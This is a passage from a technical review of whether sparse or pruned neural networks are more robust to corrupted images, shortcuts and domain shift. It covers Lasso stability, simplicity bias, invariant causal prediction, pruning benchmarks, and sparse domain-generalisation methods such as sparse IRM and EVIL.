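The theorem describes a worst case, and there are ways to mitigate the problem. The elastic net, which Wong and colleagues used for their sparse decision layers, has a stability bound that shrinks with 1/n. Combining both penalties from the example above, as the elastic net does, would give P and Q weights of about 0.14 and 0.10. Another option is to report the choice openly. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes listing several stable models and marking features such as P and Q as "substitutes".

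Some experiments that seem to show sparsity and stability improving together use a different definition of stability. In *Holistic deep learning*, Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 45 tabular and three image datasets with terms for sparsity, robustness and stability in the loss. They found that imposing sparsity and stability further improved accuracy under adversarial attack. They define stability as the worst accuracy across ten ways of splitting the data into training and validation sets. A model that switches between P and Q could do well on this measure, since both features are about equally accurate until the data change.

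### Which feature survives?

When two features stop being correlated after a distribution shift, a sparse model's robustness depends on which one it kept. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. Feature A is y plus random noise with a variance of 1, and feature B is y plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Both features are then standardised to have a variance of 1. The correlation with y is 0.707 for A and 0.894 for B, and the correlation between A and B is 0.632.

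The loss is half the mean squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. If only B is in the model, its best weight is 0.894 − λ. A stays out as long as its correlation with what B leaves unexplained is no greater than λ:

0.707 − 0.632 × (0.894 − λ) ≤ λ

A's weight is zero when λ is at least 0.385, and B's weight also reaches zero at 0.894, so the model uses only B between these values. Unpenalised least squares uses both features and predicts from the sign of A + 4B, which gives B more weight because it is less noisy.

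The table shows what happens if one feature's link to the label reverses, so that the feature becomes −y plus noise. The last row shows a model that uses only A, which no value of λ would produce.

| Model | No shift | B reverses | A reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (B only) | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Least squares (both) | 98.7% | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| A only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

If B is the shortcut, least squares does badly and the sparse model does worse. If A is the shortcut, the sparse model drops it and its accuracy does not fall. If the two features are equally likely to reverse, both models average exactly 50% accuracy, and sparsity only makes the outcome more extreme. Sparsity therefore improves robustness on average only if the dropped feature is more likely to be the unreliable one.

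The theorem about noise also applies to this model, but it cannot protect against the reversal. In standardised units, reversing B moves each of its values by 1.79. The penalty that corresponds to disturbances of 0.89 per example already removes B from the model. Protecting against a change twice as large would therefore require a penalty that removes every feature.

### Simplicity bias

The L1 penalty kept B because B was the better predictor. Deep networks may instead rely on the simplest feature, even without a sparsity constraint. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the best decision boundary needs. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range.

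Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 complex five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. They then shuffled features among the test examples to see which ones mattered. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was absent, so they could learn the complex ones.

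The preference also appeared in images that combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, like those Kirichenko and colleagues later used. Four standard image classifiers relied on the digit alone, although one of them could classify the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on them. In another test, the simple feature predicted the label with only 95% accuracy while the complex ones predicted it perfectly, but small networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy.

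Shah and colleagues proved the effect for networks with one hidden layer, using a simplified version of the data with one linear and one three-band feature. Training made the weights on the linear feature larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data, and they define features more generally for such networks.

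Simplicity bias explains a network's reliance on shortcuts only if the shortcuts tend to be simpler than the features we want it to use. Shah and colleagues state this as a hypothesis. It is plausible when a network identifies cows by the grass around them, since recognising green texture takes less computation than recognising an animal's shape. If the hypothesis is true, limiting connections would probably make the network rely more on shortcuts. But some shortcuts could be complicated, and the same limit might remove those.

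The experiments also show a case where using many features protects against small perturbations. To fool a classifier that averaged evidence from all d features, an attacker would need a change whose size grows with √d, whereas a change of fixed size can fool a network that relies on one feature. In the tests, more than 99% of the attacker's perturbation budget went to the simple feature. Superposition may also make networks more vulnerable to such attacks.

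The apparent conflict with the Lasso result comes from a difference in the attackers' limits. In the Lasso theorem, every feature can change up to its own limit, so each additional feature the model uses gives the attacker another way to change the prediction. Here the attacker has one budget for all the features, so a model that relies on more of them forces the attacker to divide that budget further. Neither standard adversarial training nor combining several networks made the models use the complex features.

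### The causal argument for a few stable features

Causal theory gives a reason to prefer particular features, whether or not they are the simplest or the best predictors. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider data from several environments e, such as different hospitals or experiments. They assume that some set S of features satisfies

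yᵉ = μ + Σⱼ∈S γⱼxⱼᵉ + εᵉ

with the same constant μ, the same weights γⱼ and the same distribution of the noise ε in every environment, and with noise that is independent of the features in S. The features themselves can have any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of y form such a set, provided that the environments do not differ in how y responds to its causes. Their main results also assume no hidden variables that affect y and its causes. Under these conditions, a model that uses exactly the direct causes predicts equally well in every environment, including new ones.

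The method for finding such features has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, fit a regression and test whether its weights and errors are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every remaining subset.

If the tests have an error rate of 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the result contains only features in S. It may leave out some of them, and with a single environment it is in principle always empty, because no subset can fail the tests.

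In the two-feature example, suppose A causes y and y causes B. We can adapt the test to a yes-or-no label and compare the original environment with one in which B has reversed. The subsets {B} and {A, B} fail, and {A} passes. The empty set also passes, because the label is still +1 half the time, so no feature appears in every passing subset. A third environment in which A tends to be higher would change the share of +1 labels and rule out the empty set. The method would then select A, which predicts only 84.1% of labels correctly but keeps that accuracy when B reverses.

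An L1 penalty on the original data would select B, since nothing in those data shows that B's link to the label can change. Causal theory therefore supports using the right features, not simply using fewer. A target can have many direct causes, and leaving some out can make predictions unstable. Some methods that search for stable subnetworks are designed to supply the missing information about which features to keep.

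*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) formulates a related idea, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The joint distribution of the variables is divided into mechanisms, each describing how one variable depends on its direct causes. The hypothesis is that a small distribution shift usually changes only a few of these mechanisms. "Sparse" here describes what changes in the world, not the connections in a network.

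In the example, the causal order gives the product P(A) · P(y | A) · P(B | y), and reversing B changes only the last factor. One can also write the same distribution as P(B) · P(A | B) · P(y | A, B). Reversing B then changes the last two factors, including P(y | A, B), which a predictor that uses both features has to learn. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that a causal model needs only partial updating after a shift, while other models may need full retraining. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) looks for the causal order by counting the factors that change, which here would be one for the causal order and two for the other.

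The hypothesis alone does not guarantee robust predictions. The mechanism that produces y could be among the few that change, and then even a model based on the direct causes of y would fail. Invariant prediction assumes that this mechanism does not change.

Both arguments also require variables that correspond to real causes, and image pixels do not. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, sparse shifts make it possible to recover the separate underlying variables from data. Its penalty favours models in which each action affects few of these variables, which again differs from limiting the network's connections.

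Hidden variables make the hypothesis harder to use. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) separates changes in the true mechanisms from those that appear in the observed data. It assumes that true changes are independent and that each mechanism stays the same in more than half of the comparisons between environments. A change in a hidden common cause, or in how the data are selected, can shift several observed relationships together. Variables that repeatedly shift together are therefore a warning that something outside the data is affecting them, and that a small set of observed features may not be stable.

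## Do sparse networks hold up when the data change?

Sparse networks can classify corrupted images as well as dense ones, and sometimes slightly better, if they keep enough connections or train for long enough. Heavy pruning followed by brief retraining usually makes a network less robust. There is much less evidence about new domains than about noise and blur. None of the networks in this section was made sparse with a method designed to improve robustness.

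### Early results against pruning

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage added at five strengths. ImageNet-C is made the same way from ImageNet photographs.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, set out to explain two discouraging results. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues gradually pruned a ResNet-50 while it trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy stayed high on ordinary images but fell by as much as 40% on ImageNet-C, with larger drops at higher sparsity. Liebenwein and colleagues (2021) found a similar drop on CIFAR-10-C in ResNet-20, a much smaller network, and training on altered images did not prevent it.

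Average accuracy can also hide changes in which images a network gets wrong. If pruning corrects 20 mistakes in 1,000 images and introduces 20 new ones, the average stays the same.

### Six ways to prune one network

Diffenderfer and colleagues suspected that the pruning methods were to blame, so they compared six methods on five image classifiers, at sparsity levels from 50% to 95%. The methods fall into three pairs:

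- Two conventional methods prune either once, followed by 40 epochs of fine-tuning, or gradually during training.
- Two methods prune in rounds and retrain fully after each. One is the lottery ticket procedure. The other, learning-rate rewinding, keeps the current weights and resets only the learning rate (the size of each training step) to its high early value.
- Edge-popup and biprop never train the weights. They start with a random network and learn which weights to delete, and biprop also reduces the remaining weights to two values.

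The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 without altered images.

| Method | Corrupted, 80% sparse | Corrupted, 90% sparse | Corrupted, 95% sparse | Ordinary, 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 95.1 |
| Prune once, then fine-tune | 73.6 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 93.4 |
| Gradual pruning | 73.0 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 93.9 |
| Lottery ticket | 74.4 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 95.1 |
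| Learning-rate rewinding | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 95.7 |
| Edge-popup | 74.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 92.7 |
| Biprop | 74.3 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 92.1 |

Both conventional methods did worse than the dense network, as in the earlier studies. Learning-rate rewinding did about two points better at every level. The lottery ticket's advantage was 0.6 or 0.7 points, which is small enough that it could come from a difference in architecture. The two rewinding methods used the standard ResNet-18, while all the others, including the dense baseline, used a variant of it.

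The benchmark's 15 corruptions might happen to suit certain networks, so the researchers also added one wave pattern at a time to each image:

X′ = X + rεU

where U is a pattern, ranging from broad bands to fine stripes, ε sets its strength and r is randomly 1 or −1. In an eight-layer network at 80% sparsity, edge-popup and biprop lowered the error rate for nearly all patterns, in some cases by up to 50 percentage points. The conventional methods raised it for many patterns, in some cases by 10 points. The ranking of methods therefore does not depend entirely on which corruptions the benchmark includes.

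### Training time and starting size

The methods that prune in rounds also train for much longer. Reaching 95% sparsity took 13 rounds, each repeating 148 of the original 160 epochs. That makes 2,084 epochs in total, compared with 160 for the dense network and 200 for the network pruned once. Learning-rate rewinding trains the same weights throughout.

Diffenderfer and colleagues tested whether this matters by changing the simplest method into learning-rate rewinding one step at a time. With longer fine-tuning, the network pruned once to 95% sparsity reached 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Resetting the learning rate as well raised this to 72.6%, and pruning in four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. They conclude that repeated rounds are essential. But every round adds training, so even the four-round version takes about 750 epochs. Putting a dense network through the same training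 cycles would show how much of the gain comes from pruning.

In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) pruned each trained network once, returned the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained the ticket for 200 epochs, the same number as the dense network. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The corruption scores cover only four kinds of corruption, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.

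| Weights removed | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 65.7 |
| 50% | 94.6 | 65.9 |
| 80% | 94.5 | 64.1 |
| 90% | 94.1 | 62.9 |
| 95% | 93.4 | 61.5 |

Removing half the weights did no harm. At 80% sparsity, accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by 1.6 points. This suggests that some of the earlier advantage of lottery tickets came from longer training or repeated rounds. It is not proof, because Kim's tickets also restarted from the beginning of training instead of slightly later.

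The size of the original network seems to matter too. In Kim's tests at 80% sparsity, accuracy on corrupted images fell by 3.5 points in a network with 1.5 million weights and by 1.6 points in ResNet-18, which has 11 million. In the deeper ResNet-34, it rose by 0.5 points. The smallest network also lost 1.2 points on ordinary images, so not all of its loss is specific to corruption. Diffenderfer and colleagues likewise argue that a network needs plenty of spare capacity before pruning to be robust afterward. This could explain why Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruning harmed the small ResNet-20, even though one of their methods resembled the lottery ticket procedure.

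Size does not explain every case. When Kim removed half the weights from two pretrained networks and trained them to classify ten kinds of ImageNet object, accuracy under noise rose by 0.7 points in one network and fell by 0.7 in the other.

A theorem supports the idea that spare capacity helps. Diffenderfer and colleagues use earlier results to show that a random network twice as deep as a given dense network, and much wider, very probably contains a sparse subnetwork that approximates the dense one. Such a subnetwork would be nearly as accurate and robust as the dense network. The theorem establishes that robust sparse networks exist inside sufficiently large ones, but not that pruning will find them or that they will be more robust than the dense network.

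The result also depends on which dense network the sparse one is compared with. In a test with all 15 corruptions, Kim's 80% sparse ticket scored 71.3%, slightly below the full dense network's 72.4% but far above a small dense network's 61.0%. A designer who cannot use the full network might therefore still choose the sparse one for its robustness.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

Dynamic sparse training avoids some of these complications because it never trains a full dense network. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested SET, RigL and two related methods that gradually reduce the number of connections during training. They propose that dynamic sparse training at low sparsity makes networks more robust to image corruption.

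In their clearest example, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs), the SET network with half its connections missing did better than the dense one on 18 of 19 kinds of corruption. On CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, the methods generally helped at 30–70% sparsity. On CIFAR-10, they helped only at certain levels, such as 40%.

On the full ImageNet, the detailed results are for a ResNet-50 with only 10% of its weights at zero. The gains were largest for noise and reached nearly 25% at the greatest strength. These are relative gains, calculated as

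(sparse accuracy − dense accuracy) / dense accuracy

so if the dense network classified 8% of very noisy images correctly, a 25% gain would bring the sparse one to 10%.

To explain the gains, Wu and colleagues argue from their analysis of trained networks that repeatedly removing and adding connections acts as regularisation and makes a network rely more on low frequencies, which capture most of the outlines of large objects. Noise mostly changes high frequencies, meaning differences between neighbouring pixels, so their explanation fits the larger gains on noise. It also implies smaller gains, or none, when the damage affects broad shapes or when fine detail identifies the object.

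The evidence at higher sparsity is less favourable. Kim trained ResNet-18 with RigL at 80% sparsity, and its accuracy on corrupted images was 71.3%, against 72.2% for the dense network. This is consistent with sparsity helping only at low levels. But a network that keeps half or more of its connections is hardly easier to trace by hand than a dense one. The readable language models of Gao and colleagues keep about one weight in 1,000, which makes them far sparser than the networks in which Wu and colleagues found an advantage.

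### Altered training images matter more

In Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments, changing the training images improved robustness far more than any form of pruning. AugMix combines randomly chosen alterations of each image, excluding those that overlap with the alterations in CIFAR-10-C. It raised a dense ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%, a gain of 15.5 points. The largest gain from pruning that network to 90% sparsity was 2.4 points.

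Training with AugMix also changed the ranking of the pruning methods. Without AugMix, edge-popup and biprop had beaten the dense network at 80% and 90% sparsity. With it, they were worse than the dense network at every sparsity level, and biprop fell below both conventional methods. At 90% sparsity, edge-popup went from 2.3 points better than the dense network to 1.3 points worse. The two rewinding methods remained slightly better than the dense network at every level. At 95% sparsity, learning-rate rewinding reached 89.6% accuracy, 0.4 points above the dense network, while gradual pruning reached 87.2% and pruning once reached 85.4%. Learning-rate rewinding had a larger advantage in a network twice as wide, where it reached 91.2% at 96% sparsity, compared with 89.3% for the dense version.

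Making a network more robust to one kind of corruption can also make it less robust to another. Adding random noise to the training images raised the dense network's accuracy on noisy test images from 46.5% to 91.3%, but lowered it on images with altered contrast from 78.2% to 70.6%. An average over many corruptions can therefore favour the method that best handles the most common kind of corruption in the benchmark. For example, a network that ignores fine detail will score well on a benchmark that contains several types of noise.

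### Same accuracy, different decisions

Kim mainly asked whether a sparse network can replace a dense one without changes to the rest of the system. Many systems accept a classifier's answer if its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise send the case to a person. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 and both networks identify an image as a truck, the dense one with confidence 0.82 and the sparse one with 0.78. Switching to the sparse network means a person has to review the image, even though the answer hasn't changed.

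Kim chose cut-offs that would send about 10% of cases to review under the dense network and applied the same cut-offs to lottery tickets of similar accuracy. The tickets changed 7–10% of the accept-or-review decisions. The total number of reviews may barely change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 4.5% of images move from acceptance to review and 4% move the other way, 8.5% of decisions change but the review rate rises by only half a percentage point.

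No test of accuracy can rule out such changes. Kim proves that, for any dense network and any share of inputs, some other model gives exactly the same answers but reverses the accept-or-review decision on that share. A limit is available only for someone who also knows the confidences. If c is the dense network's confidence, c′ the sparse network's and τ the cut-off, then for any margin ε

share of decisions changed ≤ P(|c − τ| ≤ ε) + P(|c′ − c| > ε)

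because a decision can change only if the first confidence was close to the cut-off or the second is far from the first. For example, if 6% of images are within 0.05 of the cut-off and confidence moves by more than 0.05 on 3%, at most 9% of decisions change.

These were ordinary test images, so the result is not evidence about distribution shift. It also does not show that sparsity caused the changes, since training a second dense network would alter many confidences too. Kim acknowledges that separating the effect of sparsity from the effect of retraining would require such a network.

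Another of Kim's experiments suggests that retraining accounts for much of the effect. At 80% sparsity, a lottery ticket and a RigL network, both trained from random weights, changed 8.5% and 8.9% of decisions. Two pruned networks that kept the dense network's trained weights, adjusted only at a low learning rate, changed 3.7% and 3.2%. All four were equally sparse, so sparsity alone cannot explain the difference.

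### New domains and language

Corrupting an image changes its pixels but not its correct label. Wu and colleagues express this as

p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x)

where x is the image and y the label. A shortcut behaves differently, because its relationship to the label changes. A sparse network that relies less on fine detail might cope better with noise and still identify cows by the grass. Good results on CIFAR-10-C are therefore weak evidence about either shortcuts or photographs from a new hospital.

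Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a wider range of tests in *Can You Win Everything with A Lottery Ticket?*. According to Kim's summary, they found that at suitable, moderate sparsity levels, lottery tickets could keep their accuracy and match or surpass dense networks on shifted data, uncertainty estimates and interpretability, though not for every kind of shift. Performance on some shifts and the quality of the uncertainty estimates were more sensitive to sparsity.

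A related test is whether a network is less confident about images that belong to none of its classes. Kim measured how often an image from the network's classes received higher confidence than one from outside them, where 50% would be chance. Sparsity had no consistent effect on this rate. It was 86.1% for a dense ResNet-18 and 84.3% for an 80% sparse one. When half the weights were removed from two pretrained networks, the rate fell from 84.3% to 82.9% in one and rose from 83.3% to 86.1% in the other.

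Adapting to new data through further training is a separate ability. Kim trained a pretrained network to recognise 102 kinds of flower, pruned it, reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and trained it again. Accuracy was 98.2% with half the weights removed, close to the dense network's 98.5%, but only 68.2% with 80% removed. Heavy pruning may remove much of what a network needs, even when it can learn from examples of the new domain.

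The evidence on pruned language models is thinner and inconclusive. Kim cites work by Dutta et al. (2024) that compares compressed language models with the originals answer by answer, because similar overall accuracy can hide changed answers. Tong et al. (2026) measured the uncertainty of sparse language models but recalibrated each model first, so they did not test whether a pruned model can replace the original without recalibration. Neither approach isolates the effect of a new domain.

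Severe pruning can also ruin a language model before any shift occurs, as pruning with Wanda did to Gemma 3 1B. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting test is closer to a real shift. Their weight-sparse model failed on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

### Large learning rates as a common cause

Networks that are easy to prune could also be robust because the same training produced both properties. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested this by changing the learning rate. They trained image classifiers on data with built-in shortcuts. In one dataset, for example, colour predicted which digit an image showed in 97.5% of the training examples but not in the test. To measure how easily a network could be pruned, they removed a share κ of its units or filters and calculated

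accuracy after pruning / accuracy before pruning

for values of κ from 10% to 90%, then added up the results.

Larger learning rates improved both this score and accuracy on the test without the shortcut, up to the point where training became unstable. On the coloured digits, the choice of learning rate changed test accuracy by about 4 percentage points in a simple network, 23 in ResNet-18 and 31 in ResNet-50. The pattern also appeared in a pretrained transformer on photographs of faces, where the shortcut linked hair colour and gender. Large learning rates matched or surpassed six other adjustments to training, including L1 penalties, in combined robustness and prunability. Combining large learning rates with such penalties sometimes worked better still.

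Barsbey and colleagues propose the following explanation:

1. The network learns the simple shortcut first, so it is right on most examples and wrong on the few where the shortcut fails.
2. Large steps make the weights and output scores grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in both its right and its wrong answers.
3. The loss on a confident right answer is almost zero, while the loss on a confident wrong answer keeps growing.
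4. The few examples that contradict the shortcut therefore dominate the loss, and training pushes the network towards other features.

Consider a network that follows the shortcut on a batch of 100 examples, so that it gets the 90 that fit the shortcut right and the 10 that contradict it wrong. If there are two classes and the network scores its chosen answer k higher than the alternative, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on each right answer and log(1 + eᵏ) on each wrong one. The 10 contradicting examples account for 32% of the total loss when k is 1 and 99% when k is 5. In the experiments, networks in which these examples made up a larger share of the loss were also more accurate on the test. This supports the explanation but is only a correlation. The mechanism also works only if at least a few training examples contradict the shortcut, so it could not help if grass appeared behind every cow.

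As the learning rate increased, robustness and prunability improved before the network's activations became sparser. Barsbey and colleagues therefore regard activation sparsity as a by-product of large learning rates, not the cause of the robustness. If so, forcing a network to have few active units would not necessarily make it rely less on shortcuts.

A similar confound could affect the pruning studies. Learning-rate rewinding, the most consistently robust method in Diffenderfer and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests, returns the learning rate to a high value after every round of pruning, whereas their simplest method fine-tunes at a low one. The repeated high learning rates might explain part of the difference in robustness, although the learning-rate study examined shortcuts and the pruning study examined corruptions. Researchers who compare a sparse network with a dense one trained at too low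 a learning rate could attribute to sparsity a gain that the dense network would also have made at a higher rate.

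## Can a network's structure be chosen to leave out unreliable features?

Researchers can choose a structure that leaves out an unreliable feature if their training data come from several environments in which that feature behaves differently. This works well on artificial images with one known shortcut. On ordinary image benchmarks, the average gains over dense training are at most two or three percentage points, and some disappear when researchers choose the settings without using data from the test domain.

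If the two environments are sets of photos by different photographers, and 95% of the cows in one set stand on grass but only 70% in the other do, the difference is a sign that grass is an unreliable feature. Peters and colleagues tested every subset of features, but a deep network has far too many weights to test every subset of them. The methods in this section instead learn a mask that specifies which weights to keep, or divide the network into modules and learn which ones to use.

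### Testing on an unseen domain

Researchers usually test such methods on DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. Researchers train on all but one of a dataset's domains, test on the remaining one, repeat this for each domain and average the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled data, and found that ordinary training did as well under identical conditions.

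They also found that results depend heavily on how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate. *SAND-mask* (2021), a later paper that uses the benchmark, describes three rules for choosing them. Researchers can pick the settings that work best on a held-out 20% of each training domain, on whole training domains left out in turn, or on data from the test domain. The last rule is called the oracle because nobody would have such data in practice. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% under the first rule, 63.8% under the second and 68.9% under the third.

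Most of the gap between the first two rules comes from a single dataset, Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test. Ordinary training scored 52.0% on it under the first rule and 34.2% under the second. A method can therefore seem to gain several points on average when its baseline used a less favourable rule.

### Searching for an unbiased subnetwork

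A network that relies on a shortcut might still contain a smaller network that does not. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, looked for one in a network that had learned to recognise ten digits from images in which colour was a shortcut. They learned a mask over its weights on data distributed like the test data, using random gates similar to those of Louizos and colleagues. The resulting subnetwork recognised digits well without the help of colour.

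This shows that a good subnetwork exists, but not that the original network was already computing the right answer internally. Choosing a mask is a form of training, and edge-popup can make even a network with random weights accurate this way. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the result depends on what the biased network had learned.

The search also used information that a designer would not normally have. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed modular risk minimisation (MRM), which needs only the training data:

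1. Train the full network.
2. Learn a mask that keeps the loss low and removes many of the weights.
3. Return the remaining weights to their initial values and retrain them.

The procedure resembles the search for a lottery ticket, except that it selects weights with a learned mask instead of by their size. Researchers can combine it with methods that use several environments. Without such methods, the second step cannot distinguish a reliable feature from a shortcut that works equally well in training.

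### A limited budget throughout training

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features that support the same final classifier in every environment. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, added a limit on the number of weights. They minimise

Σₑ Rₑ + λ Σₑ ‖∇ᵥRₑ‖²

subject to Σᵢ mᵢ ≤ K

Here Rₑ is the loss in environment e, v holds the weights of the final classifier, and ∇ᵥRₑ is the gradient of the loss with respect to v. The gradient is zero if v is the best classifier for environment e. The mᵢ are the entries of a mask, so the limit allows at most K weights.

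For example, suppose a linear model can use either colour or shape. All the variables are standardised, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Colour has a correlation of 0.8 with the label in one environment and 0.6 in the other, while shape has a correlation of 0.5 in both. The best compromise weight for colour is 0.7, which gives a total loss of 0.51. The gradients at that weight are −0.1 and 0.1, so the second sum, which adds their squares, is 0.02. Shape has a higher total loss of 0.75, but its second sum is zero because 0.5 is the best weight in both environments. Minimising the total loss plus λ times the second sum therefore selects colour if λ is below 12 and shape if λ is above 12.

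The penalty stops working if the model has too many features. With 200 training examples and more than 200 features, a linear model can generally reproduce every label exactly, even if all the features are noise. The loss and its gradients are then zero in both environments, so the penalty does nothing to discourage this solution. Zhou and colleagues prove this for the linear case. In their tests on Colored MNIST, widening a dense network's layers from 160 to 640 units reduced the accuracy of ordinary IRM from 68.5% to 60.2%, while the accuracy of sparse IRM rose from 70.0% to 73.6%.

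They also prove that in a simplified linear setting, if K equals the number of reliable features and there are enough examples, the reliable features give the lowest loss of any set within the budget. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. However, the 2025 paper *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* presents what it calls the first correct analysis of this kind for the original method. This implies that the earlier proof is flawed, though its conclusion may still be right.

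The table shows accuracy in per cent after the shortcut reverses. The shortcut is colour in the first dataset, the background in the second, and a digit shown with each photograph in the third.

| Training method | Coloured digits | Objects | Photographs with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, dense | 22.6 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary, sparse | 23.5 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| IRM, dense | 60.2 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
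| IRM with MRM | 69.3 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| Sparse IRM | 73.6 | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary, no shortcut in training data | 74.5 | 87.9 | 83.7 |

Sparsity alone added less than three points in each case. Most of the improvement on the digits and objects came from comparing environments, and the budget made that comparison more effective. Zhou and colleagues explain the budget's effect by assuming that unreliable and random features greatly outnumber reliable ones, so the bad features cannot all fit. A single strong shortcut, such as grass behind cows, would fit into almost any budget, so only the penalty could exclude it.

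MRM did worse than dense IRM on the objects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MRM choosing its mask after training the full network. If the network comes to rely on shortcuts and noise, the mask may permanently discard the reliable features. Another way to avoid an oversized network is to start with a small one. *RELand* (2023), which estimates landmine risk, uses IRM to train a small model with a single mask over its input features.

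### Looking for weights that reveal the domain

*Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces EVIL, a method that uses the removed weights as a source of information. EVIL uses the kept weights to predict the label, such as "dog", and the removed weights to predict the domain, such as "sketch".

Every 300 steps, EVIL exchanges some weights between the kept and removed groups. It removes the kept weights with the smallest gradients on the label task, because they contribute little to it. It restores the removed weights with the smallest gradients on the domain task, because they seem to carry little information about the domain. The number exchanged falls over time, following the same cosine formula as RigL. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that uses the label for both tasks, which is equivalent to RigL, and it did worse than EVIL in all their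 comparisons.

With 60% of the weights removed, EVIL averaged 66.2% accuracy on DomainBed's seven datasets, compared with 63.8% for ordinary dense training. But this baseline matches Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results under the second selection rule on every dataset. Their average for ordinary training under the first rule was 67.0%, which is higher than EVIL's. That lead comes from Colored MNIST; on the other six datasets, EVIL averaged 70.7%, compared with 69.5% for ordinary training under the first rule and 68.7% under the second. EVIL may therefore have a small advantage on these six datasets, but it is about half the size of the reported one.

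The advantage also depends on how many weights are removed. The table shows average accuracy on the seven datasets, which Huang and colleagues compare with the dense network's 63.8%.

| Weights removed | MRM | Sparse IRM | EVIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 62.3 | 63.7 | 64.8 |
| 60% | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| 80% | 60.8 | 61.7 | 63.7 |

All three methods did worse than the dense network when they removed 20% of the weights, which is odd, since removing fewer weights should leave a network closer to the original. Sparse IRM's best result was only one point above the dense network, whereas on artificial shortcuts it had gained 24 to 51 points over ordinary training. One likely reason is that ordinary image datasets rarely contain a single dominant shortcut that reverses in the test data.

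EVIL improved accuracy less when Huang and colleagues added it to stronger methods. Adding it to SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, raised accuracy from 67.2% to 67.7%.

### Following one weight through domain-aware pruning

Gradients can also show directly whether domains agree about a weight. During training, AND-mask applies only the updates on which the training domains agree. *SAND-mask* criticises AND-mask as sensitive to the network's starting values and to noise in the training data. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) uses agreement to decide which weights of a trained network to keep.

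Their method freezes the weights W and trains one number aᵢ for each weight i. With K training domains, it minimises

(1/K) Σₖ Lₖ(W ⊙ M) + c · [average of pᵢ − (1 − s)]²

where Lₖ is the loss on domain k and M is a random mask that keeps weight i with probability pᵢ. The second term pushes the share of weights kept towards the target, 1 − s, and c sets how much this counts. The probability is

pᵢ = sigmoid(aᵢ − α S̄ᵢ)

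S̄ᵢ is a moving average of a score for disagreement between domains, and α sets how much the score counts. The score itself is

Sᵢ = −[2/(K(K − 1))] Σₘ<ₙ sign(gₘ) · sign(gₙ)

where gₘ is the gradient of the loss on domain m with respect to weight i, and the sum runs over all pairs of domains.

Suppose the training domains are photographs, cartoons and sketches, and consider a weight whose gradients in these domains are −0.02, −0.05 and 0.01:

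1. A negative gradient means that increasing the weight would reduce the loss. Photographs and cartoons therefore favour a larger weight, and sketches favour a smaller one.
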